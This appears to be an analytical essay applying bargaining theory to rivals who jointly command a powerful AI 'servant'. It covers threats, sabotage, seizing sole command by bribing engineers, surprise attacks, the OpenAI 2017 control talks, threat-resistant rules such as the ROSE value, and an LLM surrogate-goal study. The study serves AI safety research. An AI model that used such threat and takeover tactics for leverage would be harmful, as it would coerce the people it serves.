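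If the servant stays idle without a deal, A can already stop everything by refusing to sign, so withholding knowledge adds little to A's bargaining power. It matters more if the commanders can act separately without a deal. Suppose each would then control half of the servant's resources and value them in proportion to their amount. Only A knows a technical secret, and resources are worth 60% as much without it. The disagreement point is (0.5, 0.3), instead of the (0.5, 0.5) it would be if both knew the secret. Sharing the secret adds 0.2, which Nash's solution divides equally, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4.

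This advantage may not last. B could order its half of the servant to work out the secret, or buy it from one of A's employees.

### Damaging the servant

Suppose A can destroy the servant by cutting off its electricity. If the fallback is idleness, the threat does not change the disagreement point, because a destroyed servant and a permanently idle one both give the commanders nothing. The threat matters when the fallback favours B. Under Nash's solution, A gets 0.281 of the resources if the fallback is a lottery that gives A a 20% chance of sole command. If A could commit to destroying the servant instead, it would get 0.667, as with an idle servant.

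B might not believe the threat, because A would have to give up its 20% chance to carry it out. Gradual sabotage is easier to believe, because A could damage one data centre at a time while a deal was still available, like the polluting countries in Abreu and Pearce's model. But gradual sabotage also makes the result harder to predict. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players play a game in each round without a deal, and that game determines their payoffs for the round. If they are very patient, there can be many equilibria, including some in which they waste time before agreeing, though some games still lead to immediate agreement.

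The servant could presumably protect itself if instructed to. Under a joint rule, B cannot order it to guard its power lines against A, because A would not approve the order, so the instruction has to be in place before the quarrel starts. It also has to be narrow, or B could stage an attack and have the servant treat A as the culprit.

### Fighting for sole command

A could also try to take over the servant, perhaps by capturing the building where the commanders give orders or by bribing the engineers who control its list of commanders. The outcome would be uncertain. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) treats such contests as the disagreement point of a bargain.

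Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.8, the winner would take everything, and fighting would reduce each side's utility by 0.1. A then expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a fight and B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the disagreement point is (0.7, 0.1). In the running example, Nash's solution gives A 0.877 of the resources, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 0.869. A peaceful lottery with the same odds gave A 0.889 under Nash, so the losses from fighting weaken A's position a little. This is because, near this deal, a loss of 0.1 in utility is equivalent to losing a tenth of all resources for A but only about 7% of them for B.

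Both commanders would prefer any deal that gives A between 70% and 99% of the resources to fighting. They might still fight if they disagree about the odds. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, no deal satisfies both once B believes its own chance is above about 65%. Such a large mistake is unlikely if both can ask the servant who would win, but under a joint rule the servant answers only if both ask, and a commander with a secret plan would refuse to ask.

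Surprise attacks are more dangerous. Suppose whichever commander attacks first wins with probability 0.8. Each can then expect a utility of 0.7 from attacking first, so a peaceful division has to give both at least that much. No division of the resources can, because B's utility reaches 0.7 only if A gets at most 0.51. In the running example, peace is possible only if the attacker's chance of winning is below about 72%, since (0.618, 0.618) is the best outcome that gives both the same utility. Commanders who want a lasting deal should therefore make surprise attacks difficult, for instance by requiring several widely separated offices to confirm any change in who commands the servant. Changing the division cannot replace such precautions, because giving one commander a larger share leaves the other with less and therefore more reason to attack.

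### Preparing for a fight

If the odds of winning a fight determine the deal, each commander has a reason to improve its odds even if it never intends to fight. These preparations use up resources. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) ask how the choice of bargaining solution affects these preparations.

In the model, two sides dispute a piece of land. Each divides its workforce between making "guns", which raise its chance of winning a fight for the land, and working the land it ends up with. They cannot make an enforceable agreement about guns. Once both have armed, they divide the land peacefully by a rule that they knew beforehand. Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules:

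- the egalitarian solution (equal gains), which they call splitting the surplus;
- the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution;
- the equal sacrifice solution, under which both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.

If the sides are identical, they make the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under all three rules, so the rule with the fewest guns is best for both.

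This is because the rules give different weight to the threat of fighting. Under the egalitarian solution, an extra gun directly raises the disagreement payoff from which the rule measures a side's gain, while both sides bear the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, an extra gun helps only indirectly, by lowering the opponent's ideal payoff (the most it could hope to get), and it also lowers the ideal payoff of the side that makes it.

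A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each commander has one unit of staff and money. Its chance of seizing the servant equals its share of the total effort the two put into preparing for a fight. Its utility is the square root of its share of the servant multiplied by the staff and money it has left. The table below gives the results of Anbarci and colleagues' model and adds Nash's solution.

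| Rule for dividing the servant | Fraction each spends on preparing to fight | Each commander's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.453 | 0.523 |
| Nash | 0.354 | 0.569 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.350 | 0.570 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.268 | 0.605 |
| None, and nobody prepares | 0 | 0.707 |

Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's solution out of their proofs because it was hard to compare with the others, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky, as it does here. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later paper that builds on theirs, includes Nash's solution and adds trade between the two sides. When the gains from trade are large, the egalitarian or the equal sacrifice solution can support peace without arming, but Nash's solution always leads to some arming. Rival commanders could have such large gains from trade if they want very different things from the servant.

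Like the egalitarian solution, equal sacrifice needs a common scale for the commanders' utilities, which they could fight over. It also loses its clear advantage when the sides are very unequal. In numerical tests of such cases, Anbarci and colleagues sometimes found no rule that was best for both sides, though neither the egalitarian solution nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

The problem would be easier to solve once the servant is running, because the commanders could jointly order it to stop both of them from arming. Both would gain from such an order if they were equally strong. Before the servant is finished, nobody can enforce such a ban, and the commanders' own money and staff can still determine who ends up in control.

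### Bargaining before the servant is finished

An unfinished servant depends on money, chips, researchers and government permits. A commander who supplies any of these can stop supplying it, or build a rival system. Once the servant is finished, it may need none of them, and a rival system would come too late.

Suppose that if the rivals parted before finishing the servant, each would build its own system, with an expected utility of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Nash's solution with this disagreement point gives A 0.769 of the resources. If they finish an idle-by-default servant together and bargain afterwards, A gets 0.667. So A wants the charter to fix the division before the servant is finished, and B would rather settle it afterwards.

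B can probably get its way by stalling, because A's threat to leave is not credible. A would get only 0.5 by leaving but expects 0.667 if it helps finish the servant without a settled division. A needs to either make leaving worth more than 0.667 or stop contributing until B signs. A commander's ordinary strength therefore helps it in early talks only if it would use that strength when the talks fail. Fear of being left out of the finished project weakens a commander's threat to leave.

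An early deal must also hold after the power that produced it is gone. If only A's army makes B keep its word, nothing will enforce the deal once the servant starts. The commanders would have to write the terms into the servant's instructions, and each would want its own engineers to check them, since a hidden flaw could be worth more to one side than anything won in the talks.

Commitments are another reason to act early. DiGiovanni describes a phase before bargaining in which AI agents can bind themselves to limits on what they will accept, learn about each other's commitments, or prepare to make better commitments later. Human institutions could do similar things while the servant was being built. A's parliament might pass a law against accepting less than 60%. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent closes the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments, so that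 the other gains nothing by committing early to a high demand. B could similarly refuse to hear about A's law. But A could also refuse to hear about B's commitments, and the two might then discover too late that their commitments were incompatible.

### The 2017 talks over control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had talks somewhat like these early ones in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and they hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Most of the evidence comes from emails, messages and notes that emerged in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the founders, or that OpenAI published in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails. OpenAI chose what to include in its posts, and Musk's lawyers interpret some of the same notes as evidence that his co-founders deceived him.

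According to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and by the summer they agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison, wrote in September that he seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%.

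The other founders objected mainly to the command rule. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. The system did not yet exist, but they treated a founder's share of votes in 2017 as a possible claim to sole command of it later.

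Each side had ordinary means of pressure. Musk was an important donor, and OpenAI says in an earlier post that he withheld funding in the middle of the discussions. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and operations instead. Musk could also start a competing project at Tesla. The others could refuse his terms or leave, and a company that wanted to build AGI could not easily replace its leading researchers.

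OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from November 2017, after the talks about a for-profit company had failed. The notes rank three ways forward: a for-profit company with an acceptable control structure, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting to start something new. According to them, the founders also preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. So unlike the commanders of a finished servant, these founders had several fallbacks that did not depend on anyone's instructions to a machine. Brockman also wrote that they had a "great position of power" which could disappear very quickly, and he worried about what would happen if Musk started a competitor.

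The parties never agreed on shared command. Musk left in February 2018, saying he would work on AGI at Tesla, and launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023. His refusal to pay did not force a deal because Hoffman could provide the money, and OpenAI's refusal to give him control did not stop him from working on AGI elsewhere. If the servant had already been finished and decisive, neither alternative, Hoffman's money for OpenAI or a rival laboratory for Musk, would have been of any use.

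## Can a solution be designed so that threats gain nothing?

Once the commanders give each other sole control of parts of the servant, the side with the better threat gets the better deal. They might prevent this by agreeing beforehand that the servant will divide the gains by a rule that ignores threats. But the best-known rule for two sides who can hurt each other takes threats into account, and attempts to replace it have only partly succeeded.

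### The CoCo value

The rule is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains it with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each vendor chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers a day, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. They can sign binding agreements and pay each other.

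| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Profits | Half the total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each vendor gets half the total, so both want the total to be as large as possible. In the competitive part, vendor 1 gets half the difference between the profits and vendor 2 loses the same amount. The CoCo value adds the best result of the cooperative part to the result of optimal play in the competitive part:

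vendor 1's value = max (u₁ + u₂)/2 + minmax (u₁ − u₂)/2

The best cooperative result is $340 each. In the competitive part, both vendors go to the beach, which puts vendor 1 ahead by $100. Adding that $100 to vendor 1's share and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives them $440 and $240. To reach this split, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport. Kalai and Kalai report in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) that several theories of bargaining with threats, including Nash's 1953 model, lead to this value when the two sides can pay each other.

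Suppose vendor 2 buys a device that can destroy $1,000 of vendor 1's savings at no cost to vendor 2. The cooperative part stays the same, because the best joint plan does not use the device. In the competitive part, vendor 2 would use it, which lowers half the difference between vendor 1's payoff and vendor 2's by $500. The CoCo value is now −$60 for vendor 1 and $740 for vendor 2, even though vendor 2 never uses the device.

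The pseudonymous author Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing worse ways to hurt each other. If a player has an option that is worth nothing to them but that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid, the player gets $500. Commanders who used the CoCo value would therefore have a strong incentive to have a superintelligence invent such options. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) develop a value for games with any number of players. One of their axioms gives everyone the same amount if no group has an effective threat, so any inequality in their theory has to come from threats.

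Kalai and Kalai consider voluntary arbitration, in which the players use an arbitrator only if they want to. The commanders might agree to let the servant apply the CoCo value, because it always gives a player at least what it can guarantee itself, a property that *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) calls individual rationality. Vendor 1 could reasonably accept even −$60, because without an agreement the device could leave it with −$700.

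A commander under joint command faces no such device, so it should reject any version of the rule that counts attacks by the servant among the other commander's options. If the rule counts only each commander's power to refuse, neither has an advantage in the competitive part, and they divide a pie equally.

### Why more options can hurt

The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms set out by Kalai and Kalai. The first two require that the players' total is as large as possible, and that a player who does better than the other in every outcome gets the higher value. The third requires that a fixed bonus to a player is simply added to that player's value. Under the last two, adding an option that only mixes existing ones changes neither player's value, and gaining an option never lowers a player's own value.

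Diffractor would drop the last axiom, and uses the game of Chicken to show why. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1.

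If A's car has no steering wheel, a sensible B swerves and A gets 5. If A's car has one, the drivers are in identical positions and an impartial rule gives each of them 3, so having a steering wheel lowers A's payoff by 2. The CoCo value gives A 3 in both cases, because it treats B's ability to crash into a car that cannot turn as a threat for which A must compensate B.

According to Diffractor, the proof behind the CoCo value goes wrong in a similar way. It starts with a player whose only action happens to be very harmful to the other side, and who may well deserve a good deal. The axiom then requires at least as good a deal for a player who has the same harmful action and many harmless ones. But someone might pay a lot to a player whose only option, by chance, was to fire a weapon, without owing anything to a player who could choose not to fire it.

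Without the axiom, a commander who might lose by revealing an option could keep quiet about a useful one. Kalai and Kalai think an arbitrator should reward players for revealing options, or at least not punish them, because the arbitrator needs to know all the options to find the largest total payoff.

### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

Diffractor's first fix changes the disagreement point. The action each side plans to take if bargaining breaks down must maximize its own payoff, given the other side's plan. The two sides then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

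If talks broke down, both vendors would go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. An agreement adds $280, split equally, so they again get $440 and $240. The device no longer helps vendor 2 if firing it costs even one dollar, because vendor 2 would have no reason to fire it after talks failed. If firing it is free, however, firing is also a best response, and the threat can work again.

Diffractor admits two problems. First, there are usually many such fallbacks. In Chicken, A can dare while B swerves, which gives A 5, or A can swerve while B dares, which gives A 1. In either case, neither driver would want to switch, given what the other is doing. Diffractor also allows fallbacks that use a shared random signal, much as drivers use a traffic light to decide who goes first, so a lottery between these two outcomes can give A anything from 1 to 5 on average. The drivers would therefore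 have to bargain over which fallback to use.

The second problem is extending the repair to several players. What a group could get by itself depends on whether everyone else would unite against it, act separately or fight each other. Diffractor sees no obvious way to choose among these assumptions.

One reader replied to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that extreme threats may be credible. The proposed solution assumes that each side decides what to do after bargaining breaks down, when carrying out a threat would only hurt it. But an agent might instead choose in advance a policy for every situation, and stick to it because having that policy benefits it. In Chicken, "always drive straight" can be an excellent policy if the other driver can predict it. Some decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, recommend choosing policies this way.

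The reply is especially strong when a servant carries out the policies. A human commander might not follow through on a threat after bargaining breaks down, but an obedient servant would carry out any valid order. So showing that a threat would be irrational to carry out does not help much. The commanders would have to agree beforehand that the servant will reject policies containing such threats, or ignore them when it divides the gains.

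### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, one side can act and the other can only give it utility, which is again transferable. Suppose B controls part of the servant and can open a mine, worth 10 to A and 40 to B, or build a harbour, worth 65 to A and 25 to B.

The harbour has the larger total, 90. Under the ROSE value, B gets 40, which is the most it could get by simply pleasing itself, and A gets the other 50. B builds the harbour and A pays B 15. (Strictly, A adds a cent to make B prefer this.)

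The table compares the ROSE value with the two earlier rules. In the second row, B can also seize land from A, and doing so is worth −50 to A and 39 to B. In the third, B has come to like the land slightly more.

| B's options | CoCo value (A, B) | Best-response fallback (A, B) | ROSE value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine or harbour | 30, 60 | 30, 60 | 50, 40 |
| Also a seizure worth 39 to B | 0.5, 89.5 | 30, 60 | 50, 40 |
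| The same seizure, worth 41 to B | −0.5, 90.5 | −0.5, 90.5 | 49, 41 |

The CoCo value rewards B for being able to seize the land even when B would rather have the mine. With a best-response fallback, the seizure does not matter until B prefers it to the mine, and then A suddenly loses 30.5. This gives B a strong reason to start wanting A's land, or to pretend to. Under the ROSE value, A loses only 1. Diffractor wanted a rule without such jumps, which is one reason to prefer the ROSE value to a best-response fallback with an equal split.

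For this simple case, Diffractor proves that no other rule satisfies a certain set of axioms. The proof works as follows for the mine and the harbour:

1. Suppose B can only build the harbour or press a button that gives A 50 and B 40. A can guarantee itself 50 by refusing to pay, and B can guarantee itself 40 by pressing the button. The total cannot exceed 90, so they get exactly 50 and 40.
2. Now let B destroy any amount of its own or A's utility, whatever else it does. A threat-resistant rule must not react to this, so the result stays the same.
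3. Add the mine. B could already produce the mine's payoffs by pressing the button and destroying 40 of A's utility, so the mine is a redundant option and changes nothing.
4. Remove the button and the power to destroy. B has lost options, so it gets at most 40. But B can still guarantee itself 40 by opening the mine, so it gets exactly 40, and A gets the remaining 50.

Step 4 assumes that a player never gains by losing options, an axiom that Diffractor rejects in general. Diffractor finds it plausible here because A can only pay, so B is never like the driver who would be better off without a steering wheel.

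When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages each side's payoffs from two imaginary games. In each game, one side moves first and assumes that the other will respond in its own interest. The first mover pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest combined payoff. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first mover what it would have got, and keeps the rest.

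If vendor 1 moves first, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 there too, so vendor 1 lets it have $100 for working at the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 moves first, it takes the beach and can secure $140, which leaves $540 for vendor 1. On average, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120. Vendor 2 does worse than under the CoCo value even without the device, so it would not welcome the change of rule.

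Diffractor then considers a "destruction game", in which each player can, alongside any ordinary move, destroy the others' utility up to some limit without losing any of its own. The ROSE value stays the same however large the limits are. Vendor 2 would therefore gain nothing from its device, because the device lowers what vendor 1 could get alone and what the two could get together by the same amount. Diffractor proves this result for any number of players, and also that every player gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

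Other parts of the theory are less settled. Diffractor has an argument that the ROSE value is also the only solution when both players in a two-player game can act, but is not satisfied with the argument's axioms, which are less obvious than those of the simple case. Diffractor also hopes to prove that a version of the theory for players who cannot pay each other always has a solution, but one condition of the intended proof fails.

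### Conditional threats and useful work

The theorem covers harm that a player can inflict no matter what the victim chooses, but the harm in a conditional threat depends on the victim's choice. Suppose A acquires a weapon that would destroy 1,000 of B's utility if B opened the mine, but would do nothing if B built the harbour.

If A moves first and uses the weapon, B's best response is to build the harbour for 25, so A gets 65. If B moves first, it still secures 40 and leaves A with 50. The ROSE value is therefore 57.5 for A and 32.5 for B, compared with 50 and 40 without the weapon, so A gains 7.5 from having it. Under the CoCo value, A would gain 35, rising from 30 to 65.

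A more powerful weapon would not help A any further, because the ROSE value never gives a player more than the best it could get without being paid, which for A is 65. Conditional threats can still gain something within this limit. Diffractor expects that if both sides perfected them, the result would resemble a fair coin toss over which side gets everything it wants. A superintelligence that could watch every move and punish only the unwelcome ones would be well suited to such threats.

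Another objection is that the ROSE value does not reward useful work. One reader imagined a baker who has already made bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The bread is now worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent. The reader answered that the baker should phone Alice before he buys the ingredients. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

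Commanders would face the same difficulty with knowledge. In the earlier example, A knew a technical secret that would raise the value of B's half of the servant from 0.3 to 0.5. Nash's solution gave A 0.6 and B 0.4. Under the ROSE value both get 0.5, so A gains nothing by sharing the secret. To gain from it, A would have to sell it before doing the research.

The two problems are connected because withholding the secret and destroying 0.2 of B's utility both leave B 0.2 worse off without reducing A's utility. The CoCo value rewards A for both powers, and the ROSE value rewards A for neither. A rule that rewarded useful knowledge but not weapons would need some standard of what B was entitled to.

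### When would the commanders consent?

A commander that already has a good threat will probably refuse to adopt the ROSE value. If B can seize A's land, B gets 89.5 under the CoCo value but only 40 under the ROSE value. A could pay B to accept the ROSE value, but B would want at least 49.5, which is everything A would gain.

The commanders are more likely to agree to the rule while they still have joint command, when neither has a threat to give up. A can also refuse to give B sole control of anything until B accepts the rule. If B expects to find better threats than A later, B may hold out for something in return, but A can always keep joint command instead.

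A commander could also use a threat to get the rule repealed. Suppose B, now in control of its own part of the servant, threatens to flood A's cities unless A joins it in ordering the servant to abandon the ROSE value. A might sign, and the servant would then have a valid joint order. To prevent this, the commanders could make the rule impossible to repeal, but they would then be stuck with a theory that its own inventor calls incomplete.

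The ROSE value is calculated from the payoffs, so unlike a clause against harming the other commander, it needs no definition of harm. But it does need the commanders' true utilities on a common scale. If B claimed that the mine was worth 60 to it instead of 40, B would get 60. Because B could veto an investigation of its preferences, A should accept the rule only if B approves one first.

### Making threats less destructive

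A more modest approach lets threats succeed as often as before but reduces the damage when they fail. It gives an AI agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to be threatened in place of something that matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on adverts against Bob. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

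In the pie example, A's threat lowers A's utility by 0.1 and B's by 0.6 if the talks fail, and gets A 0.75 of the pie if they succeed. Suppose the system that negotiates for B treats some harmless spending by A as just as bad as the attack. A still gets 0.75 by threatening that spending instead. But if there is a 5% chance that the talks fail, B's expected utility rises from 0.2075 to 0.2375, because B now loses only its share of the pie when they fail.

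For this to work, A must believe that B's negotiator treats the two threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios to test whether agents based on language models can do this. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the ordinary version and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. The tests also included pointless threats, which the agents should ignore.

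They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often an agent gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They tried four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired responses;
- three separate prompts, which ask the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation;
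- the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best and the three-step method came close, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the agents should have behaved as usual. The three-step method changed their behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the model could reason step by step, and by more than 10% when it could not.

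The evidence is limited. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old by 2026. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The agents could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A threat between commanders might involve third parties or allow many kinds of response, which would make it harder to say what counts as treating a surrogate threat like an ordinary one.

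Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a conflict that leaves nobody worse off, however the parties would have behaved without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of Chicken. Player 2 has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, but player 2 would never choose it because swerving is always better. The players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving, and to let binding commitments and payments determine the result.

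If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. In general, a payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Each player loses 2 in a crash instead of 9, the payoff for giving way rises from 1 to 3, and the payoff for winning stays at 5. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the players should behave as they would have before. Neither needs to know who would have won.

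This makes consent easier to get than for the ROSE value, because nobody has to give up a bargaining advantage. But under joint command, a commander could still demand payment for its signature. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also point out that a game can have many safe improvements and that the players must agree on one. They tested their methods on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made safe improvements far more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

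*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) avoids part of this problem. It considers agents that commit simultaneously and can verify each other's commitments, for instance by reading each other's code. The paper behind this post, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), calls the method renegotiation. If the agents' original strategies would lead to conflict, their programs replace that outcome with one that is better for both.

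Each agent has reason to use such a program, provided it does not expect the others to bargain more aggressively in response. Together, the programs guarantee each agent at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the pie example, the other side gets everything in that outcome, so the guarantee is 0. This would protect the commanders from the −0.7 that each gets when both carry out their threats, but it would not stop the one with the better threat from taking most of the pie.

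## Can the commanders bargain without a given disagreement point?

If the commanders bargained over the disagreement point, that bargaining would need a disagreement point of its own. Some theories instead derive the disagreement point from the feasible set or from how a conflict would go, or replace it with a common scale for the commanders' utilities.

The commanders cannot simply leave out the disagreement point. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) cites a proof by Conley, McLean and Wilkie that no rule based only on the feasible set satisfies the standard axioms of bargaining theory. Utility scales have no natural zero, so a rule needs some point from which to measure each side's gain.

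### Choosing the compromise and the fallback together

Vartiainen's example is two roommates who share the only available apartment in town. If they cannot agree on house rules, they still have to live together, and nobody can predict how that will go. Commanders who cannot leave a finished servant are in a similar position.

Vartiainen's extended Nash solution picks two outcomes at once, a compromise s and a reference outcome r. Both must be feasible, and r must not be better than s for either side. Of all such pairs, the solution picks the one with the largest product:

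(s_A − r_A) × (s_B − r_B)

In the running example, r is idleness, (0, 0), and s is the ordinary Nash solution, (0.667, 0.577). Vartiainen proves that this is the only rule that satisfies Nash's four axioms, restated for pairs. The proof applies Nash's argument at both ends of the feasible set. If we rescale the utilities so that s is (1, 1) and r is (−1, −1), the set fits inside a symmetric rectangle with s and r at the midpoints of opposite sides. If everything in the rectangle were feasible, the axioms would imply these midpoints as the solution. Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets us remove the rest of the rectangle without changing that solution.

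The extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is easier to draw. It starts with the smallest upright rectangle that contains the feasible set. Both commanders get their best outcome at the rectangle's top right corner and their worst at its bottom left corner. On the diagonal between these corners, the highest feasible point is the compromise and the lowest feasible point is the disagreement outcome. In the running example, these are (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 0).

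In the planet example, the servant can leave the planet untouched (1, 0), settle all of it (0, 1), or settle part of it in a way that both commanders value at 0.7. The rectangle's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both infeasible. The diagonal between them enters the feasible set at (0.5, 0.5), a fair coin toss between the two extremes, and exits at (0.7, 0.7). So the disagreement outcome is the coin toss and the compromise is partial settlement. The extended Nash solution gives the same pair.

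With two commanders, the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always gives a single answer. A convex feasible set touches the left and top sides of the rectangle on or above the diagonal, and the bottom and right sides on or below it, so the diagonal must cross the set. The extended Nash solution is guaranteed to give a single answer only if the edge of the set has no straight segments.

With three commanders, the diagonal can lead to a compromise that is worse for all of them than another available outcome. Suppose A and B want different projects and C is equally happy with either, so the possible outcomes are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), idleness at (0, 0, 0), and lotteries between them. C always gets as much as A and B together, so the three utilities are equal only at idleness. The construction then picks idleness as the compromise too, although a coin toss between the projects would give (0.5,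 0.5, 1). In *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011) identify the class of problems in which the solution is single-valued, which they describe as large, and derive the solution from axioms on parts of that class.

### Which outcomes count, and who carries them out?

Both solutions depend on how bad the feasible outcomes can get. Suppose again that the worst the servant could do is worth −3 to A and −1 to B. If this counts as feasible, it becomes the disagreement outcome under both solutions, because it maximizes the product and lies at the bottom left corner of the rectangle. A then gets as little under each solution as if somebody had instructed the servant to do its worst.

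Vartiainen's roommates are in less danger, because he counts only arrangements that both would keep to without outside enforcement. A superintelligence can enforce almost anything, so someone would have to decide which of its possible actions belong in the feasible set. The commanders would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the fallback.

Something must also make the disagreement outcome happen if the talks fail. If the servant would in fact stay idle, the planet would stay untouched, which is A's favourite outcome. A would then have no reason to accept 0.7 just because a theory's disagreement point is a coin toss worth 0.5. Vartiainen criticises the literature on arbitration for rarely explaining why the arbitrator's chosen disagreement point would come about if the talks failed. In an earlier version of *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, the disagreement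 outcome is what happens if the parties reject the compromise. The published version also allows it to be only a reference point, which a commander with a better fallback could ignore.

The charter could close this gap by ordering the servant to work out the disagreement outcome and carry it out after a deadlock. For the planet, this seems fairer than leaving the servant idle. But the commanders would have to accept the rule before the servant started running, and A, who does best if the servant stays idle, would have a reason to refuse.

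A related proposal, *Anchoring on Utopia*, starts from a reference point that depends on the ideal point and on the parties' bargaining power, so it is little help to commanders who are trying to work out that power.

### A disagreement point for every dispute

*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) replaces the single disagreement point with a disagreement function, D. For every set S of outcomes that might be in dispute, D(S) gives the utilities the parties would get if they fought over S.

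This approach needs only one axiom, called independence of individually irrational alternatives. The agreement must stay the same if we remove every outcome that gives somebody less than fighting would. Removing these outcomes leaves less in dispute, so a fight would have a different result, and the axiom then applies again to the smaller set.

In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they went to court, lawyers would take seven, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. Any agreement must give them at least two and one, so they can settle those three euros and argue only about the remaining seven. A dispute over the seven would give them another two and one, so they can settle on four and two. They repeat this until nothing is left in dispute, and end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both give them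 5.50 and 4.50, because both equally divide the seven euros saved on lawyers.

Each sibling can work out the steps in advance, without actual talks. The steps lead to a single efficient agreement if, at every step, fighting would give at least one side noticeably more than the worst it could get from an agreement. An earlier version, *Endogenous bargaining power*, requires that fighting always give at least one side more than its worst agreement would, and that small changes in what is at stake never cause large changes in the result. If fighting would leave both sides with their worst outcome, the axiom removes nothing and the theory makes no prediction.

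Esteban and Sákovics insist that the disagreement function is a fact about the situation that theorists are not free to choose. In their example, two sides compete for a prize of 1, and each side's chance of winning depends on its effort and its strength. Suppose one side is 1.5 times as strong as the other, and the cost of effort is proportional to its cube. Both sides then make the same effort, and the stronger side wins with probability 0.6. After subtracting the cost, a fight is worth 0.52 to the stronger side and 0.32 to the weaker. In the agreement, the stronger side gets 0.52/(0.52 + 0.32), or 62%, of the prize.

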